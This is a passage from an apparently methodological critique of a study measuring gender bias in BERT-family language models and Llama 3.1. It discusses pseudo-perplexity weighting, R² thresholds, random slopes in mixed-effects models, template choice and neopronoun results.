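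Another problem is that the weight partly depends on the outcome. The pseudo-perplexity of "my mother is cautious" includes the probability of "mother", which is also the numerator in the association score. If "mother" were ten times as likely with another trait and nothing else changed, the score would rise by ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and the weight would rise by a factor of about 1.8 in a sentence of four tokens. High scores therefore tend to get more weight. This effect cancels out of the bias score if it is the same for men and women, but not if the scores for one gender vary more. lme4 does not correct for it, because it treats the weights as known in advance. Leaving the gendered word out of the pseudo-perplexity would remove the direct link between weight and score.

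Rare words are also a problem because models split them into several tokens, and when only one token is hidden, the others make it easier to predict. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that this inflates the scores of such words, and proposed also hiding the tokens to the right within the same word. If Shrestha and colleagues hid one token at a time, as Salazar and colleagues did, they could have given too much weight to an unusual trait word such as "sagacious", the opposite of what they intended.

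The weights also complicate comparisons between language models. Each model supplies its own weights, so BERT-large and RoBERTa-large can have the same gender gap in every sentence and still get different bias scores.

### Deciding whether a model is biased

Shrestha and colleagues call a language model unbiased on a group of traits if the bias score is not significant at the 95% level, or if it is significant but gender explains less than 1% of the variance in the scores. The second condition is useful because, with thousands of sentences, even a tiny gap can be significant.

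They calculate the share of variance, R², with a package that Stoffel, Nakagawa and Schielzeth (2021), in *partR2*, introduced. R² is the variance due to the fixed effects divided by the total variance. Gender is the only fixed effect here, and if half the sentences are male, its variance is β₁²/4:

R² = (β₁²/4) / (β₁²/4 + σ_T² + σ_W² + σ²)

Following the psychologist Jacob Cohen's guidelines, the researchers call an R² from 0.01 to 0.09 small, from 0.09 to 0.25 medium, from 0.25 to 0.64 large, and anything higher very large. By the formula, the gap β₁ is 0.2 times the total standard deviation of the scores when R² is 0.01, 0.6 times when it is 0.09, and equal to the standard deviation when it is 0.25.

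R² therefore measures the gap relative to everything else that makes scores vary. In the study, a bias score of 1.00 for jobs held mostly by men has an R² of 0.50, while a score of 1.01 for emotional stability in BERT-large has an R² of 0.04. Shrestha and colleagues treat a low R² as a sign that the bias is small, but it can also mean that the researcher chose templates or words that vary widely.

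One of their own checks illustrates this. They repeated the BERT-large analysis with 7 common pairs of gendered words instead of the 94. For openness, the bias score fell only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.31, but R² rose from 0.009 to somewhere between 0.03 and 0.06, which changed the verdict from unbiased to a small bias.

Three details of the method are unclear. The first is how the researchers tested the bias score. They say they used Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two independent groups and can't include random effects or weights. If they applied it directly to the association scores, the test didn't account for the structure that the mixed-effects model was meant to handle. They may instead have tested the coefficient β₁. lme4 doesn't supply p-values for coefficients, and *Package 'lme4'* (Bates, Maechler and colleagues, 2026) points users to simulation or to add-on packages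 such as lmerTest. lmerTest usually uses Satterthwaite's approximation, which is closely related to Welch's method, and this could explain why the researchers called their test Welch's.

The description of the confidence intervals for R² also mixes two methods. Shrestha and colleagues report 1,000 rounds of a "parametric bootstrap" but describe creating each new dataset by sampling with replacement. A parametric bootstrap instead simulates new scores from the fitted model and fits the model again, and lme4's version by default draws new template and word shifts each time. Sampling sentences with replacement would reuse the same six templates in practically every round. partR2 uses the parametric method, so they probably calculated the intervals correctly and misdescribed the method. The verdict depends only on the estimate of R², so an error in the intervals wouldn't change it.

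The third uncertainty is how the weights enter R². The formula assumes one error variance, but in the weighted model σ² is the variance for a sentence with a weight of 1, which the language model predicts perfectly. Every real sentence has a larger variance. Multiplying all the weights by 5 would make σ² five times as large without changing the bias score. If the software put σ² into the formula unadjusted, R² would be too high and would depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights, so the cut-off of 0.01 would have no fixed meaning.

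### What the model leaves out

The model has no random slopes for gender. In lme4's notation, a variable whose effect may differ between items goes before the bar. For example, Bates and colleagues write (Days | Subject) to let the daily effect of lost sleep on reaction times differ between people.

The equivalent terms for the trait study would be (gender | template) and (gender | trait word), which would let each template and each trait have its own gender gap. Without them, any variation in the gap goes into the error term, and the uncertainty of the bias score doesn't properly reflect the choice of templates and traits. The formula also has no term for whether a template contains the word "personality", as four of the six do. The researchers found that this strongly affects the gap.

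The model also has no random effect for the gendered words. Each word appears in every template and with every trait, which gives about 48 sentences per word in the RoBERTa-large example. The model treats the errors in those sentences as independent, even though a word like "abbess" or "stepmother" may raise or lower all of them. The word list is also uneven, since "lady" appears in four of the 94 pairs.

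The comparison with 7 pairs suggests that this omission matters. All nine bias scores for BERT-large were lower with the shorter list, and six fell by more than half. The score for extroversion dropped from 0.71 to 0.11. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the method is only slightly sensitive to the choice of gendered words, which is fair for R² but not for the bias score.

A model that covered all three sources of variation would be

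association score ~ gender + (gender | template) + (gender | trait word) + (gender | word pair)

Each bracket now stands for three quantities: the variance of the average score, the variance of the gap, and the correlation between the two. Apart from the error variance, lme4 would have to estimate nine quantities instead of two, three of them from only six templates.

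## What random effects do to the estimate and its uncertainty

When every template occurs with every target word, and equally often with both groups, random effects change the bias score's margin of error but not the score itself. Random intercepts usually make the margin a little smaller. Random slopes can make it several times larger, so that a bias that was highly significant without them is no longer distinguishable from zero.

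### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose a test has T templates and W target words, with K sentences per group for each combination of the two. (T and W are counts here, not the individual shifts they stood for in the trait model.) With random slopes, the model is

score = β₀ + u + v + (β₁ + b + c) × gender + e

The template shifts the average score by u and the gender gap by b, and the target word shifts them by v and c. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) uses the same equation for people responding to test items, and also codes the two conditions as +½ and −½.

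Now average the scores for each gender over all the templates, words and sentences:

male average = β₀ + mean u + mean v + ½ × (β₁ + mean b + mean c) + mean male error

female average = β₀ + mean u + mean v − ½ × (β₁ + mean b + mean c) + mean female error

Both averages cover the same templates and words, so mean u and mean v are identical in the two lines and disappear on subtraction:

bias score = β₁ + mean b + mean c + (mean male error − mean female error)

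β₁ is the gap the researcher wants to know, the average over all the templates and words that could have been in the test. The other terms are the luck of the draw. The average of T independent draws has a variance equal to the variance of one draw divided by T, and each gender's error is an average over TWK sentences. If σ_b² and σ_c² are the slope variances for templates and words, and σ² is the residual variance, then

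variance of the bias score = σ_b²/T + σ_c²/W + 2σ²/(TWK)

The square root of this is the standard error, which doesn't include the intercept variances. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the same result for experiments in which each participant takes part in both conditions. The standard error of the difference between conditions depends on how much participants vary in their response to the conditions, but not on how much their averages vary.

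The formula requires each slope to equal the full gap between conditions. Judd and colleagues code the conditions as +1 and −1, which makes each slope half the gap, so slope variances estimated with this coding need to be multiplied by four. Coding them as 0 and 1 makes each slope the full gap, but the intercept variance then describes only the group coded 0.

The formula also assumes that template and word change the gap separately. If the gap also depends on the particular combination of template and word, as the results of Delobelle and colleagues suggest, the formula needs a fourth term equal to the variance of those combination effects divided by TW.

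### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the test is about the size of one personality-trait analysis by Shrestha and colleagues. It has 6 templates, 7 trait words and 94 pairs of gendered words, so each gender has 6 × 7 × 94 = 3,948 sentences. The bias score is 0.70. The standard deviations are:

| Source of variation | Average score (intercept) | Gender gap (slope) |
|---|---|---|
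| Template | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Trait word | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Residual | 2.5 | |

Put into the formula, they give

0.8²/6 + 0.3²/7 + 2 × 2.5²/3,948 = 0.1067 + 0.0129 + 0.0032 = 0.1227

and a standard error of 0.35. Templates account for 87% of the variance, words for 10% and the thousands of individual sentences for 3%.

Other analyses of the same data give the same bias score but report a different standard error. The simplest is a pooled comparison, which treats all 7,896 scores as independent and ignores where they came from. It counts every kind of variation as error, including a quarter of each slope variance, because a template that widens the gap by 0.8 moves each score by only 0.4. The total is 9.17, and the standard error is √(2 × 9.17/3,948) = 0.068. (With only six templates, the sample would usually vary a little less than the population, and the figure would be nearer 0.066.)

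Another option is to give each template and each word its own dummy variable with a fixed coefficient. The dummies absorb the differences in average score, leaving an error variance of 6.43, which consists of the residual variance and a quarter of the slope variances. This lowers the standard error to 0.057. Random intercepts also absorb these differences and give the same result, because with 658 sentences per gender in each template there is almost no shrinkage, and any shrinkage would affect both genders equally.

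| Analysis | Bias score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.70 | 0.068 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Dummies for template and word | 0.70 | 0.057 | 0.59 to 0.81 |
| Random intercepts | 0.70 | 0.057 | 0.59 to 0.81 |
| Random intercepts and slopes | 0.70 | 0.350 | −0.15 to 1.55 |

Only the last interval includes zero. It is wide because both its standard error and its multiplier are large. With thousands of independent observations, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. Here the multiplier has to be larger because most of the uncertainty comes from the spread among templates, and six templates give a poor estimate of that spread.

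How much larger depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the standard error. Schielzeth and Forstmeier (2008), in *Conclusions beyond support*, explain that this number is close to the number of individuals (here, templates) when slopes vary a lot, and close to the number of data points when they hardly vary. Satterthwaite's approximation puts a figure on it. The six template gaps have 5 degrees of freedom and contribute 0.1098 to the variance, counting the sentence noise in them. The seven word gaps have 6 and contribute 0.0160. The result is

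0.1227² / (0.1098²/5 + 0.0160²/6) ≈ 6.1

and the multiplier is 2.43. This matters for the verdict. With 1.96, the interval would run from 0.01 to 1.39 and just miss zero.

The narrow intervals are appropriate for some purposes. If a company always uses the same six templates and cares only about those, the templates are the whole population and their slopes add no uncertainty. The interval of 0.59 to 0.81 is then about right. It covers the variation between sentences within those templates and trait words, such as the effect of using other gendered words, but it can't support a claim about English in general.

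So whether to let the gap vary matters more than whether to call the intercepts fixed or random. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler reached a similar conclusion in *Fixed or random?* for ecological data with few groups. The choice of model had little influence on false positive rates and statistical power when the effect was the same in every group, but it mattered when the effect differed between groups.

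### How random intercepts can make a result look more certain

Adding random intercepts to the pooled analysis cut the standard error in the example by about a sixth. According to Barr and colleagues, random intercepts usually have this effect because they remove variation from the residual, which makes the test of the main effect more sensitive.

If the gap is the same in every template and for every word, adding random intercepts improves the analysis. The true standard error would be 0.056, but the pooled analysis would give 0.067, so it would find bias in about 2% of unbiased language models instead of the intended 5%. Random intercepts would restore the 5% rate.

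Random intercepts alone do not prevent false positives when the gap varies across templates and words. Suppose the slope variances are the same as in the example, but the true average gap is zero. Bias scores from repeated draws of templates and words would then have a standard deviation of 0.35. A researcher who uses only random intercepts and reports a standard error of 0.057 would call any score beyond ±0.11 significant, and about 75% of the scores would be that far from zero. The pooled analysis would give a false positive about 70% of the time, so random intercepts make the rate slightly worse here. Yet readers who see "mixed-effects model" in the methods section may think the analyst has dealt with the problem.

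Schielzeth and Forstmeier wrote that people in behavioural ecology, their own field, commonly believed random intercepts accounted for all repeated measurements. They simulated 30 animals with several measurements each. A trait changed differently across measurements in each animal, but the true average change was zero. With random intercepts alone, the estimated average change was significant in 23% of the datasets in one version of the simulation and about 10% in another, which had a different number of measurements per animal. The estimates were unbiased, but the intervals were too narrow. With random slopes, the false-positive rate was about 5% in both versions.

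They also used real data on the eggs of 30 pairs of zebra finches. Eggs get bigger over the laying sequence, by an amount that varies between females. The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to two fictitious treatments, 10,000 times for each of four clutches, and tested whether treatment changed the growth in egg size. Depending on the clutch, the effect was significant in 8.5% to 35% of runs with random-intercept models. For yolk colour, the range was 11% to 41%. With random-slope models, the rates were between 4.5% and 6.1%.

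According to Schielzeth and Forstmeier, the size of the problem depends on how much the slopes vary, how much scatter there is around them and how many measurements each individual contributes. The formula for template tests shows the same three quantities. Dividing the full variance by the part that comes from the residual gives

1 + WKσ_b²/(2σ²) + TKσ_c²/(2σ²)

which is about 39 in the example. WK is the number of sentences per gender in each template. The ratio has no upper limit, so the more sentences a researcher generates from the same templates, the more misleading the random-intercept interval becomes. With ten times as many sentences, the false positive rate in the example would rise from 75% to 92%.

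Treating sentences from the same template as independent can understate the uncertainty of a bias estimate. Template tests are unusually exposed to this problem because a script can generate hundreds of sentences from one template, far more than the five eggs an ecologist might get from a clutch.

Real slope variances may be smaller than the invented ones. The closest comparison in research on people is *Modeling stimulus variation in three common implicit attitude tasks* (Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd, 2016), which reanalyzed tests of implicit bias, such as one that times how quickly people sort faces and words when a Black face shares a key with "bad". About 3,200 people took each test. The usual analysis averages over the faces and words, which made the test statistics about 60% too large. In the invented example, the random-intercept statistic is 12.3 (0.70/0.057), about six times the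 random-slope statistic of 2.0. Correcting for a 60% inflation would leave a statistic of 12 highly significant, but one of 2.5 would no longer be significant. Researchers can only tell whether their result would stay significant by estimating the slope variance, which Shrestha and colleagues didn't do.

Simulations by Barr and colleagues and by Matuschek and colleagues found more false positives when a model left out random slopes for effects that varied between groups. Matuschek and colleagues also found that including unnecessary slopes reduced statistical power.

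The intercept-only model is still a common starting point. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) warns against treating a language model's responses as independent and gives sample code with random intercepts for session and test item. Lin adds in a note that random slopes may be needed if the experimental condition varies within sessions or items. Crossed template tests always meet this condition because gender varies within both templates and target words.

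### More sentences or more templates

K appears only in the last term of the variance, which is already the smallest. Even with infinitely many sentences per template, the standard error in the example would fall only from 0.350 to 0.346. Reducing the number of sentences per gender in each cell from 94 to 10 would shrink the test from 7,896 sentences to 840 and raise the standard error only to 0.386.

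Barr and colleagues open their paper with the example of a pet-food company that serves two recipes, morning and evening, for 28 days and records 56 meals. The evidence for the second recipe is weaker than it first appears because only seven cats took part. Each cat has its own taste, so feeding the same cat again gives better information about that cat but little about other cats.

More trait words would not help much either, because the template term contains only T. Seventy words instead of seven would bring the standard error down to 0.33. What helps is more templates, even if the total number of sentences stays the same:

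| Templates | Sentences per gender in each cell | Total sentences | Standard error | 95% interval if the score stays at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94 | 7,896 | 0.35 | −0.15 to 1.55 |
| 6 | 940 | 78,960 | 0.35 | −0.14 to 1.54 |
| 12 | 47 | 7,896 | 0.26 | 0.14 to 1.26 |
| 47 | 12 | 7,896 | 0.17 | 0.34 to 1.06 |

Doubling the number of templates and halving the sentences in each narrows the interval enough to exclude zero, while a tenfold increase in sentences doesn't. The standard error falls by less than the square-root rule would suggest because adding templates doesn't reduce the variance from the seven trait words. At 47 templates, the trait words contribute about as much variance as the templates do, and from there on it makes sense to add more of both.

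When planning a study, Lin advises counting independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, rather than raw responses. In Gan and colleagues' audits of chat models, for example, 200 answers came much closer to the overall average when they were spread over more kinds of prompt.

The calculation in the last row of the table treats the sentences within a cell as unrelated, but in the trait study they come from pairs of gendered words that recur in every template. If the gap also varies between word pairs, the variance needs another term, the slope variance for pairs divided by the number of pairs. If that slope has a standard deviation of 1, the new term is only 0.011 with 94 pairs and makes little difference. With the same 12 pairs in all 47 templates, it is 0.083, and the standard error goes back up to 0.34. Rotating the pairs, so that each template gets a different 12 and all 94 appear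 equally often, keeps the standard error at about 0.20 without adding sentences.

The formula also assumes that new templates are drawn independently. Forty-seven slight variations on "[person] is [trait]" may well share most of their gap, in which case they would provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent templates.

### Direct and indirect templates in BERT-large

A comparison by Shrestha and colleagues shows how much the gap can depend on the template. They call two of their six templates indirect ("[person] is a [trait] person" and "[person] is [trait]"). The other four are direct, meaning they contain the word "personality", as in "[person] possesses a [trait] personality" or "People admire [person] because of [pronoun] [trait] personality". They included the word to steer the language model towards the intended meaning, so that "clean", for instance, would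 describe someone's character and not their hygiene.

For BERT-large, the paper fits the random-intercept model to each type separately and to all six templates together. A positive score means BERT-large associates the positive traits more with men. The last two columns of this table are not from the paper, and their calculation follows.

| Trait group | Indirect (2 templates) | Direct (4 templates) | All six | Standard error across templates, at least | 95% interval for all six |
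|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.49 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.51 | −0.32 to 2.30 |
| Order | 1.58 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.30 | −0.09 to 1.47 |
| Resourcefulness | 2.06 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.40 | −0.16 to 1.88 |
| Serenity | 1.95 | −0.32 | 0.47 | 0.48 | −0.76 to 1.70 |
| Extroversion | 1.60 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 1.40 |
| Agreeableness | 1.74 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.36 | −0.33 to 1.55 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 to 1.04 |
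| Emotional stability | 2.50 | 0.28 | 1.01 | 0.47 | −0.19 to 2.21 |
| Openness | 1.69 | −0.22 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.69 to 1.39 |

BERT-large meets the researchers' criteria for bias on every trait group with the indirect templates and on none with the direct ones. They conclude that the choice of template strongly affects bias detection. This difference between templates is a difference in slopes, which random intercepts can't represent.

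The paper gives no standard error that allows for this, but the published averages are enough for a rough one. For emotional stability, if templates of the same type have the same gap, two of the six gaps are 2.50 and four are 0.28. Their mean is 1.02, close to the published 1.01, and their standard deviation is 1.15. Dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 0.47. Six templates give 5 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.57, so the 95% interval around 1.01 runs from −0.19 to 2.21.

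Assuming equal gaps within each type favors the published result, because any difference between, say, the two indirect templates would raise the standard error above 0.47. Variation between trait words, which the calculation ignores, would also raise it. By comparison, an analysis that treats the sentences as independent would have a standard error of about 0.05, based on the reported effect size of 0.04 and a total of roughly 9,500 sentences.

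On the same assumption, seven of the nine intervals include zero. Conscientiousness is the clearest exception, because its two averages are closest together. Extroversion is the other, but a little variation within the types would bring zero into its interval. The intervals that include zero are so wide that they also include gaps twice as large as the published ones, so they aren't evidence that BERT-large is unbiased. Six templates of such different kinds can't give a precise estimate of the average.

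A defender of the original analysis has a good reply. The researchers chose the two types on purpose, before they saw any scores, so the difference between them isn't random variation and shouldn't count as such. Template type belongs in the model as a fixed effect that interacts with gender:

association score ~ gender * type + (gender | template) + (gender * type | trait word)

With the asterisk, the model includes the effect of gender, the effect of type and their interaction. The interaction here is the difference between the two gaps, 2.50 − 0.28 = 2.22. The random slope for template then covers only the variation within a type, which could be far less than 1.15.

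The random terms for trait words and templates differ because only a trait word can have its own interaction between template type and gender. Each trait word occurs in both types of template and with both genders, but each template belongs to only one type. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, repeats the guideline that an item needs a random slope for an interaction only if every factor in the interaction varies within that item, though he considers the guideline inadequate on its own. A template still needs a random slope for gender, since two indirect templates can have different gaps.

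Whether the finding would be significant under this model depends on the standard deviation of the gaps within a type, which the paper doesn't report. Six templates in two types leave 4 degrees of freedom to estimate it. Ignoring the other sources of error, the difference of 2.22 between the types would be significant if that standard deviation were below about 0.92, and the indirect gap of 2.50 would differ significantly from zero if it were below about 1.27. Both conditions seem plausible. For the direct gap of 0.28 to differ significantly from zero, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.20.

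The reply means that there is no longer one bias score. The overall 1.01 is an average of two quite different gaps, weighted by the number of templates of each type, and the study happened to have two indirect templates and four direct ones. With three of each, the average would have been 1.39, and with four indirect and two direct, 1.76. To report a single number, a researcher would have to decide how much each type should count.

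The word "personality" also may not cause the difference. Both indirect templates are short sentences built on "is", while the direct ones use other constructions. Three of the four direct templates also contain a second gendered word, such as "her", which the researchers hid from the language model. A cleaner test would add "personality" to an indirect template and change nothing else. The table's nine rows don't help identify the cause, because they all use the same six templates.

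### When the estimate does change

The bias score is the same under every analysis only if the design is balanced and the model is linear, and real tests often don't meet these conditions.

**Unequal numbers of sentences.** A pooled average counts every sentence equally, so a template with more sentences has more influence. A random-intercept model does much the same, because it assumes a single gap and gives most weight to the template with the most data on it. A random-slope model treats each template as one draw from a population and, leaving the target words aside, weights its gap by

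1 / (σ_b² + 2σ²/n)

where n is the number of sentences per group in that template. The toxicity test that Seshadri and colleagues examined had one template with about 72,000 sentences and another with about 100. In a pooled average, the first counts 720 times as much as the second. With the variances of the worked example, a random-slope model would give them weights of 1.56 and 1.12, or about 1.4 to 1. If the two templates have different gaps, the bias score could change completely. Schielzeth and Forstmeier note that mixed-effects models cope with unbalanced data in general, but that estimates of the variances can become unstable when the imbalance is strong.

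The trait study is close to balanced, so differences in sentence count have little effect on its scores. For emotional stability, each template had between 1,457 and 1,730 sentences, averaged across the seven language models.

Weighting sentences by pseudo-perplexity unbalances a balanced design, because a template full of common sentences then counts for more. This may be why some published overall scores differ from the plain average of the six templates. For empathy, that average is 0.88 and the published score is 0.99.

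**Missing cells.** The intercepts cancel only if both groups occur in the same templates with the same words. In the first section's table of invented job scores, the bias score is 0.40. If a filter removes the lowest-scoring sentence, "He applied for the position of gardener", the male average rises and the pooled gap becomes 0.53. Adding dummy variables for template and job reduces the gap to 0.47, because they account for the missing sentence's low-scoring template and job. Letting the gap also vary by template and job brings it back to 0.40, but only because the table contains no random error. So when cells are missing, random intercepts improve both the estimate and its apparent precision.

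**Nonlinear models.** Many audits record a yes or no instead of a continuous score, and analysts usually fit these with logistic regression, which measures the gap in log-odds. On that scale, template intercepts don't cancel when results are pooled. Suppose a chat model approves men more often than women by 1.0 in log-odds in each of two templates. In a lenient template, it approves 92.4% of men and 81.8% of women. In a strict one, it approves 18.2% and 7.6%. The pooled rates are 55.3% and 44.7%, a gap of only 0.43 in log-odds, while a logistic model with an intercept for each template would estimate the gap at 1.0. Both figures are correct, but 0.43 is the gap between the pooled approval rates and 1.0 is the gap within a template. In percentage points, the gap is 10.7 either way, so a researcher who wants to compare a mixed-effects estimate with a simple difference in rates should first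 convert both to percentage points.

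## What the random-intercept model found

Before studying personality traits, Shrestha and colleagues used their random-intercept model to rerun two published studies of gender bias in BERT. One, by Bartl and colleagues, fills five templates with 18 person words and 60 job titles.

The other study is Limisiewicz and Mareček's *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (2022). Their main aim was to remove stereotypes from a language model while keeping facts about gender, such as that "she" refers to a woman. To measure the stereotypes, they put 104 nouns with no fixed gender, mostly jobs but also words such as "victim" and "customer", into six short sentences each. These included "[pronoun] works as [noun]" and "[noun] said that [pronoun] loves [pronoun] job". They compared only "he" with "she" or "his" with "her". Their score is the change in the log ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities when the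 noun is revealed. This equals the difference between the two pronouns' association scores, so both studies use the same scale.

| Words tested | Original bias score | Random-intercept model | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 evenly split jobs | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 20 jobs held mostly by women | −1.18 | −0.83 | 0.24 |
| 20 jobs held mostly by men | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 104 nouns | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

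Shrestha and colleagues conclude that their scores match the originals in size and direction. Algebraically, the scores should match in balanced designs like these, so the match suggests that they reproduced the original scores correctly. It doesn't show that the mixed-effects model is better than a plain average.

### Why the score for women's jobs fell

The score for jobs held mostly by women is 30% smaller than the original. Random intercepts alone can't have caused this, because every job occurs in every template with all 18 person words. The likely cause is the weighting by pseudo-perplexity, though the paper doesn't report a fit without weights. A difference in the code or data could also be the cause, but it would have to affect one group of jobs and leave the other two almost unchanged.

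The weights lower the score if the jobs with the largest gender gaps occur in sentences that are harder for BERT to predict. Bartl and colleagues found very strong associations for "housekeeper", "receptionist", "secretary" and nurses, and very weak ones for "paralegal", "speech-language pathologist", "billing clerk" and "dental hygienist", most of which are phrases. When "hygienist" is hidden, "dental" still helps BERT predict it, but nothing in "My mother is a ___" helps it predict "secretary". Kauf and Ivanova showed that the same effect occurs within a single word that a model splits into pieces. Phrases would therefore tend to get low pseudo-perplexities and high weights.

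The weights wouldn't have to differ much. Suppose half of the jobs had a gap of −2.00 and the other half −0.36, for an average of −1.18. If sentences with the second kind of job had 2.5 times the weight, the score would be −0.83. The jobs held mostly by men include almost as many phrases (11 of 20, compared with 12), so this explanation works only if the gap is less closely tied to the length of the title in that group.

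### What a small effect means for the 104 nouns

Shrestha and colleagues call the bias in the second study small because gender explains only 6% of the variance in the scores. But the original paper lists a score for every noun, and in the version of BERT they reran, 91 of the 104 nouns lean male. The scores run from −2.85 for "nurse" to 1.29 for "firefighter".

These scores also show how much the gender gap varies between nouns, which a random slope for nouns would estimate. Limisiewicz and Mareček give a mean square of 0.504 and a mean of 0.352, so the variance is 0.504 − 0.352² = 0.380 and the standard deviation is 0.62. (Their table apparently gives the square of the mean, 0.124, as the variance by mistake.) Dividing 0.62 by √104 gives a standard error of 0.06 for the mean, and so a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.47. The average lean towards men is therefore well established for nouns of this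 kind in these six sentences. The paper doesn't report how much the lean varies between sentences.

Three nouns, "nurse", "housekeeper" and "receptionist", account for much of the spread. Without them, the mean would be 0.44 and the standard deviation 0.38. R² would probably rise, even though BERT's behavior on the other 101 nouns would not change.

### Seven language models and nine groups of traits

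The main study covers seven models from 2018 and 2019. They are the base and large sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a version of BERT with far fewer parameters), plus DistilBERT, a compressed BERT. The findings can't be carried over to the chat models of 2026.

A negative score means the model associates the positive traits more with women. A group of traits counts as biased if the score is significant and R² is at least 0.01.

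| Language model | Parameters | Bias scores | Trait groups counted as biased | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 12 million | −0.47 to 0.05 | 0 of 9 | 0.002 |
| ALBERT-large | 18 million | −0.56 to 0.12 | 0 of 9 | 0.004 |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | −0.37 to −0.05 | 6 of 9 | 0.037 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | −0.36 to −0.08 | 1 of 9 | 0.010 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | −0.43 to 0.54 | 3 of 9 | 0.02 |
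| BERT-large | 340 million | 0.35 to 1.01 | 8 of 9 | 0.041 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | −1.08 to −0.26 | 8 of 9 | 0.127 |

In DistilBERT and the three base models, 29 of the 36 scores were significant, but only 10 also passed the R² threshold. The only two medium-sized effects in the whole comparison were in RoBERTa-large, for serenity (−1.08) and extroversion (−0.86).

Shrestha and colleagues describe ALBERT as unbiased between men and women, although its scores are no closer to zero than those of other models. For serenity, ALBERT-base has a score of −0.47 and DistilBERT has a score of −0.36, yet only DistilBERT counts as biased. This is because ALBERT-base's scores vary much more for reasons other than gender. The formula for R² implies that they have a standard deviation of about 5, compared with about 1 for DistilBERT.

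The researchers also note that larger models tended to be more biased, but say they can't claim size as the cause. The pattern is weak because it relies on R² as the measure of bias, and the two largest models lean in opposite directions. BERT-large associates all nine groups of positive traits more with men, while RoBERTa-large associates all nine more with women. BERT-base also leans towards women throughout, so the direction differs even within one family.

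All of these results come from a model without random slopes. The paper gives separate scores for direct and indirect templates only for BERT-large, so the rough intervals in the previous section can't be repeated for RoBERTa-large. But if RoBERTa-large's gaps vary between templates about as much as BERT-large's typically do, the standard error is about 0.40 and a score has to be beyond ±1.03 to be significant, which only the score for serenity is. Nine scores in the same direction add little evidence, since they share six templates and one list of gendered words.

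The comparison with people is similarly inconclusive. In self-report questionnaires, women score higher than men on agreeableness and lower on emotional stability. RoBERTa-large matches the first finding and BERT-large matches the second, but BERT-large shows the opposite of the first. The seven models disagree with each other, so a few matches are likely by chance.

### Neopronouns and Llama 3.1

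Shrestha and colleagues then compared the male and the female words with five neopronouns ("co", "vi", "xe", "cy" and "ze"), newly coined pronouns that some non-binary people use. They took the set from *MISGENDERED* (2023), a study of how well language models use such pronouns.

In most models, the bias against neopronouns was small or absent. The exception was the ALBERT family, which showed no bias between men and women by the same criteria. In ALBERT-base, the gap between male words and neopronouns was 7.4 to 8.5 for every group of traits. A gap of 8 means showing the trait multiplies the odds of a male word over a neopronoun by about 3,000. The gaps were 2.5 to 4.1 in ALBERT-large and no more than 1.7 in the other five models.

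Such large numbers may have more to do with rare words than with traits. When a model splits a word into two pieces, the word's score is the sum of two log ratios, so it can move further. The five neopronouns also have no partners in the other groups, so any peculiarity of "xe" or "cy" directly affects the gap.

*MISGENDERED* also attributes models' poor use of neopronouns partly to how rarely neopronouns appear in the training data. When told which neopronoun a person uses, LLaMA-7B got it right only 16.5% of the time, but this rose to 51.6% after two worked examples.

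The same problem affects an extension to Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model that predicts text from left to right. The researchers replaced the association score with the model's loss on the whole sentence, which is higher for less expected sentences. Losses for men and women differed by less than 0.1, which wasn't significant. Sentences with neopronouns had losses 1.4 to 1.7 higher, with R² between 0.15 and 0.26.

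Unlike the association score, the loss doesn't subtract a baseline measured with the trait hidden. A rare pronoun therefore raises the loss of every sentence it occurs in, whether the next words are "is generous" or "is late". So the result shows that Llama 3.1 assigns neopronouns low probability, not that it associates the people who use them less with generosity.

### Other gendered words and negative traits

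The scores for men and women also depend on which gendered words are used. With 7 common pairs instead of 94, BERT-large's score for empathy fell from 0.99 to 0.39. The empathy words multiplied the odds of a male word relative to a female word by 2.7 with the long list and by 1.5 with the short one. The score for serenity fell from 0.47 to 0.10 and, like extroversion, no longer counted as biased. The long list includes words such as "abbess", "czarina" and "manservant", so the short list is better for measuring how BERT-large treats mothers and fathers.

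The main study used only positive traits, so RoBERTa-large's lean towards women could mean that it associates women with good qualities, or with descriptions of character in general. As another check, Shrestha and colleagues added a negative opposite for each trait, such as "timid" for "bold", and reversed the sign of the negative traits' scores. They left out two templates that suit only positive traits.

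Most of the bias disappeared. The score for serenity went from −1.00 to −0.08, for extroversion from −0.76 to −0.07 and for agreeableness from −0.70 to −0.01. Only resourcefulness still counted as biased, though its score went from −0.75 to −0.40.

The bias may have disappeared for either of two reasons. RoBERTa-large may associate women with negative traits as well as positive ones, in which case reversing the sign makes the two halves cancel. The researchers instead point to the weights. Where the bias disappeared, the negative sentences had pseudo-perplexities 43% to 91% lower than the positive ones, which gives each negative sentence roughly 2 to 11 times the weight of a positive one. Negative sentences with no gender gap could hide the bias in the positive ones at the upper end of that range, but not at the lower end.

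For order and emotional stability, the combined score changed sign, from −0.23 to 0.10 and from −0.17 to 0.19 respectively. This couldn't happen if the negative sentences had no gap, so the negative words in these two groups must also lean towards women. Separate scores for the negative traits would show whether the same is true in the other groups. If so, the main study's scores for RoBERTa-large mostly measure how readily the model connects women with character descriptions, good or bad.

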